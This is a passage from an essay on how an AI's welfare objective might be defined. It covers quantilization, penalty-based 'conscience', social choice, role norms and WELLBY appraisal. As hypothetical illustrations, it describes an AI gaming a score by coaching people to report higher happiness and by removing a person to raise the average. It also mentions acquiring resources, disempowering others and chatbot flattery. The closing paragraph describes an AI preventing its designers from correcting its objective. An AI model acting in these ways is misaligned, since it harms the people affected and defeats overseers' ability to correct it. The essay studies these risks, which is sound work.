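Uncertainty makes an AI less likely to act confidently on a contested theory, such as one that favors Z, but it doesn't correct mistakes that the theories share. If an AI coaches everyone to report higher scores, the total, the average and the lowest score all rise, so an AI unsure which of these to maximize would still have reason to do it. Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents that are certain of an open-ended objective will nearly always try to disempower others, while uncertain ones will do so only to agents that probably threaten a wide range of objectives. One reason to doubt this is that an AI that can't decide between A and Z still has a reason to acquire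 energy and computers, which would help bring about either.

### Limits on optimization

Another approach keeps the score but stops the AI from pushing it as high as possible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paper *New paper* (2015) illustrates the danger with an AI that tries to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. The simplest version of the approach is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's word for accepting an option that is good enough. A more careful version is quantilization, which Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed in 2015. A quantilizer ranks the actions that people would ordinarily consider, takes the best fraction q of them, and picks one at random.

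Suppose people would ordinarily consider 1,000 plans for making Ana, Ben and Chidi happier. One plan coaches them to rate their happiness higher, which raises the reported total by 10 points but helps nobody. The other 999 really help, by amounts spread evenly between 0 and 4 points.

| How the AI chooses | Chance of coaching | Average real gain |
|---|---|---|
| Any plan at random | 0.1% | 2.0 |
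| At random among plans that report at least 3 | 0.4% | 3.5 |
| At random among the top 10% | 1% | 3.8 |
| At random among the top 1% | 10% | 3.6 |
| The highest-scoring plan | 100% | 0 |

Satisficing does well here because honest plans can reach the target of 3 and the AI picks at random among the plans that reach it. But a satisficer could also meet the target by taking the highest-scoring plan. If the designer sets the target at 5, not realizing that no honest plan can reach it, coaching is the only plan that qualifies.

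A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of plans is at most ten times as likely to choose any given plan as an AI that picks from all the ordinary plans. The average harm it causes is therefore at most ten times the average harm of ordinary plans, even if nobody knows which plans are harmful. In general, picking from the top fraction q of plans limits average harm to 1/q times the ordinary average.

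This is reassuring only if the ordinary harm is very small. If one ordinary plan in a million is catastrophic, the AI's risk could be as high as one in 100,000 per decision. At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 100,000 decisions would be about 63%. Caution also makes the AI less capable. If only one ordinary plan in a billion would cure a disease, an AI picking from the top 10% has a one in 100 million chance of choosing it. It is also hard to say which actions are ordinary for an AI that can do things no person has ever done. Quantilization works well against extreme and unexpected plans, but it doesn't correct the score itself, so it can't help if the score gives Chidi's losses the wrong weight.

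A designer can also use a welfare score only to block bad actions. The AI Safety Book calls this an artificial conscience. The AI has some other goal, and Q is the reward it expects from an action. A separate model estimates the action's effect on wellbeing, U. If U falls below a threshold τ, the AI subtracts a penalty γ:

adjusted Q = Q − γ if U < τ, and Q otherwise

Suppose a smart speaker expects a reward of 7 for suggesting that a child touch a coin to a live plug, and 5 for suggesting a puzzle. A wellbeing model scores the coin suggestion at −6 and the puzzle at 2. If the AI subtracts a penalty of 10 from the expected reward of any suggestion scoring below −5, the coin suggestion's value drops to −3 and the speaker suggests the puzzle. But if the expected reward for the coin suggestion were 16, its value after the penalty would be 6, and the speaker would still suggest it. The penalty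 works as a veto only if it is larger than any difference in reward the AI could find.

Using a measure of welfare to block bad actions requires much less of it than maximizing it does. Electrocution is bad for a child on every account of welfare, and a model can recognize this even if the steps on its scale aren't equal. The difficulty returns when an action affects many people. In a city of a million people whose welfare averages 6, an AI could kill one of them and lower the average by only 0.000006, so a threshold on the average would not stop it. A threshold that protects each person separately may block a vaccination campaign if one person will have a severe reaction, even though the campaign would save thousands of lives. To allow the campaign and forbid the killing, a designer has to decide which risks to one person are acceptable for the sake of others.

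### Letting society choose the definition

A designer who doubts their own right to define happiness for everyone could have the AI learn people's views and act on some combination of them. Proposals of this kind include coherent extrapolated volition and "bottom-up" ethics, in which a machine picks up values from the people around it, as a child does. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that anyone who builds such a system must first decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. The designer can't leave these decisions to the AI, because the AI's answers would depend on what the designer had already chosen. Baum compares this to elections, where women in the United States first gained the vote when men, who already had it, voted to extend it.

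Each choice about whom to include can change the result. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, and leaving children out would shift the combined view on questions where young people think differently. Future generations can't take part unless somebody speaks for them. Advanced AIs might also deserve a say, but their owners could copy them until they outnumbered everyone else.

How people's values are measured matters just as much. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future compared with the present, in which annual discount rates ranged from −6% to infinity. At −6%, a benefit of 100 points in fifty years counts as about 2,200 points today, and at an infinite rate it counts as nothing. Some of the spread arises because the studies asked about different things, such as money or health, but Baum attributes much of it to their methods. Even one person can seem to hold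 opposite views. If an environmentalist drives fast, a self-driving car will learn one thing from her driving and another from her answers about how people should drive.

Asking what people would think after careful reflection doesn't solve the problem, because reflection can lead to conclusions most people would reject. Baum gives the example of the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned that it is wrong to have children.

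Combining the views then raises the problems that voting was supposed to avoid. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released in 2016, learned from whoever talked to it, so a persistent minority taught it obscenities. Giving each person one vote would have prevented that, but it lets a majority override a minority that cares much more. Weighting votes by how strongly people feel requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences, and some people won't accept any trade-off. If one person would never permit heavy pollution and another would never permit limits on driving, an AI that takes both literally has to compare two infinite weights.

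Suppose Ana, Ben and Chidi vote on whether to maximize their average or their lowest score, knowing that the first rule leads to Plan X and the second to Plan Y. Ana and Ben choose the average, and Chidi loses 3 points, as he would have if the designer had imposed that rule. With three rules to choose from, their preferences could also form a circle, as they did over the park, the clinic and the school.

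Baum concludes that consulting society can at most reduce how far designers impose their own views. Consultation is still worthwhile because it can make the choice more legitimate, even though it doesn't remove the need to choose. A designer who decides only how to run the vote has less control than one who defines happiness alone, and people can vote again if they dislike the result.

### Norms for each role

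*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the search for a single aggregate target. It proposes that each AI system follow norms suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. The paper argues that chatbot training already works partly like this. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether it would improve their own lives, so their choices are evidence about a standard more than about what they want.

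They propose that a general AI assistant follow the ideal of a good human assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what its user values. If the user is torn between a career and living near family, it helps them think without pretending that one option scores higher. It lets their values change without manipulating them, and it refuses to help them harm others. It isn't trying to raise anyone's happiness score, so it has no reason to coach people's answers or to want Chidi gone.

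Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that anyone could build an AI that maximizes humanity's combined preferences. They argue that planning everything centrally can take exponentially more computation than letting people and firms plan for themselves. They add that nobody in a position to build such an AI has an incentive to make it impartial, and that building it would concentrate enormous power. The argument about power is stronger than the one about computation, because a central planner that couldn't find the best possible outcome might still find a better one than people reach now.

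The main objection is that an AI serving one person still affects other people. Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, where an AI does what its operator wants, from social alignment, where it also considers its effects on others. An obedient AI can still spread misinformation or drive down wages. Self-driving cars also affect other people through the energy they use. According to Baum, one study found that a car's energy use per mile could vary by 13% depending on its programming.

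Suppose a million people own self-driving cars. Driving fast is worth 1 point to each owner, and the pollution from each fast car takes 0.000002 points from everybody. If all the cars drive fast, each owner gains 1 point and loses 2. All of them would therefore accept a speed limit, and they can agree on it without comparing one person's happiness with another's. Negotiated norms work best in cases like this.

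Now suppose 100,000 of the owners drive for a living, and speed is worth 5 points to each of them. With no limit they are 3 points ahead, so they would reject a limit for everyone. If they alone could drive fast, they would be 4.8 points ahead and everyone else would be 0.2 behind. Both groups prefer this to having no limit, but the other 900,000 would do better still with a limit for everyone. Whether the exemption is a fair compromise depends on whether people start with a right to drive fast or a right to clean air. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that agreements should start from a fair position, but deciding what is fair means deciding how much each group's claims should count.

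They accept that failing to agree is dangerous when AI systems seriously harm others. Among other things, they suggest that an AI could follow the norms people would agree to if they negotiated, which would reduce the need for real negotiations. Somebody, or the AI itself, would then have to predict the agreement, including how the two groups of drivers would settle.

Role-based norms still involve trade-offs between people, but each norm settles only the trade-offs within its role. The harm from a bad norm for cars is limited to the roads, and people can change the norm without redefining happiness. This protection is weaker if millions of assistants run on the same few models, since they may all make the same mistake at once.

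### An assistant trained for long-term wellbeing

Anderson and colleagues want to keep wellbeing as a training target but confine it to one kind of product. They argue that AI companies should offer at least one mode that users can switch on for help with relationships, habits and hard decisions, and should train and test it for its long-term effects. Users would choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them, or challenges them as a coach would. When it disagrees, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it.

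They give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer each time, but after several weeks of hearing it the user may have put off facing the truth. Training on one answer at a time can't detect this. The researchers suggest three other signals:

- The cheapest is to score single answers for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone see another person's point of view.
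- A model could learn to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out.
- The most expensive is to follow users for days or weeks and compare whole conversations by whether people ended up with more clarity or less regret.

The first two need checking against what later happens to people, because the AI might otherwise learn to produce the features without the benefit.

This would correct the short-term focus that led chatbots to flatter people. It would also avoid some of the problems with W, since the assistant doesn't control a population and people can leave. But a company that trains one model on many users' results still averages over them. Suppose a blunter style of advice helps 90 users by 1 point each and harms 10 by 5 points each. The average change is +0.4, so training favors the blunter style. If the 10 who were harmed stop using the mode and don't answer the follow-up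 survey, the measured average is +1. Losing its unhappiest users has raised the company's score, much as an AI could raise W by removing Chidi.

Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by saying that users choose the mode and can turn it off, though they admit that default settings and labels still steer people. They agree that follow-up surveys are noisy and raise privacy concerns, but point out that companies already train on engagement, which also affects people's lives and gets less scrutiny. They also want limits on harm to people outside the conversation, because a user's satisfaction does not measure those people's interests. These are good replies to the claim that companies should not try. But the proposal reports no trial of the mode, so it is still unknown whether it would improve anyone's life.

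### Wellbeing points in public policy

The British government already puts a price on happiness scores. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) tells officials how to use answers to questions such as "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", scored from 0 to 10. The unit is the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction for one year. According to HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction*, the recommended value is £13,000, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. The low figure comes from the value the government already places on a year of healthy life.

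Suppose a scheme to reduce loneliness costs £500,000 and raises the life satisfaction of 200 people by 0.3 points for a year. That makes 60 WELLBYs, worth £780,000 at £13,000 each, or £1.56 for every pound spent. Officials can also work out how small the average gain would have to be for the scheme to stop covering its cost. It would have to be below about 0.19 points at £13,000 per WELLBY, or below 0.25 points at £10,000.

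A second scheme at the same cost might raise 600 people by 0.3 points and lower 40 people by 3 points. It also produces 60 WELLBYs, so an AI that maximizes the total would be indifferent between the two schemes, but an official could prefer one. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), which sets the rules for appraising public spending, says the government doesn't choose projects solely by their ratio of benefits to costs. Officials must also consider who gains and who loses, the risks, and effects they can't express in money. Their appraisal doesn't set the government's objectives, and ministers or other decision makers make the final choice.

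Some researchers would give the score a larger role. LSE's *Placing wellbeing at the centre of government decision making* describes a project by Christian Krekel and colleagues that defines the value of a policy as its effect on citizens' self-reported life satisfaction. Even then, officials would use the score to judge policies that people had proposed for other reasons. Trade-offs estimated from surveys contain large errors, so it helps that an official who sees an absurd result can question it before anybody acts.

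The Green Book also defines social value as value to UK residents. This may be reasonable for a government spending its taxpayers' money, but an AI that pursued the same objective worldwide could give no weight to everyone else's suffering.

### The case for an explicit score

Every policy that affects several people favors some of them over others, whether or not anyone writes down a formula. In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) use this to argue for explicit welfare objectives. They write welfare as a weighted average of what each person gets, much like Gips's formula, and point out that ordinary machine learning already fits this form. A system that maximizes accuracy treats each correct prediction as equally valuable, whoever it is about, so it follows a rule about distribution that nobody may have chosen.

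One of their examples is a school that uses a model to decide which students should receive extra help. Suppose 900 students come from well-off families and 100 from poor ones. Model 1 predicts correctly for 95% of the well-off students and 50% of the poor ones, a total of 905 correct predictions. Model 2 predicts correctly for 90% and 80%, a total of 890. A school that maximizes accuracy chooses Model 1. If a correct prediction is worth three times as much to a poor student, Model 1 scores 1,005 and Model 2 scores 1,050, so the school should choose Model 2. Someone might dispute the weight of three, but choosing by accuracy alone assumes a weight of one, and stating the weight explicitly lets people argue about it.

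This is a strong argument against anyone who rejects welfare scores because they require comparing people. Governments make such comparisons anyway, as Hibbard also noted. Rosenfeld and Xu acknowledge the standard criticisms, including that welfare economics relies on subjective judgments and that someone must set the weights, but abandoning the score wouldn't eliminate those judgments.

The fact that every decision weighs people somehow isn't enough to justify the average objective. A council that builds a clinic instead of a park makes one trade-off without committing itself to an exchange rate between health and recreation for every future decision, and its choices over the years may fit no formula at all. So the argument doesn't show that every decision should follow a single formula, let alone that an AI should maximize it.

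An explicit score is easy to criticize, but that helps only while people can act on the criticism. Officials who use WELLBYs compare a handful of proposals and can reject the top-scoring one if it looks wrong. They can also use their judgment to consider what the score leaves out. A powerful AI whose only aim is to maximize the score has no such judgment to fall back on, and it searches far more options than any official could.

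Publishing the formula would let people find such mistakes, but the AI might stop them from fixing it. Suppose critics persuade the designer to give more weight to the worst-off, so that the AI would choose Plan Y instead of Plan X. The average would then fall from 6 to 5.67. An AI designed only to maximize the average would have a reason to prevent the change if it could foresee it.
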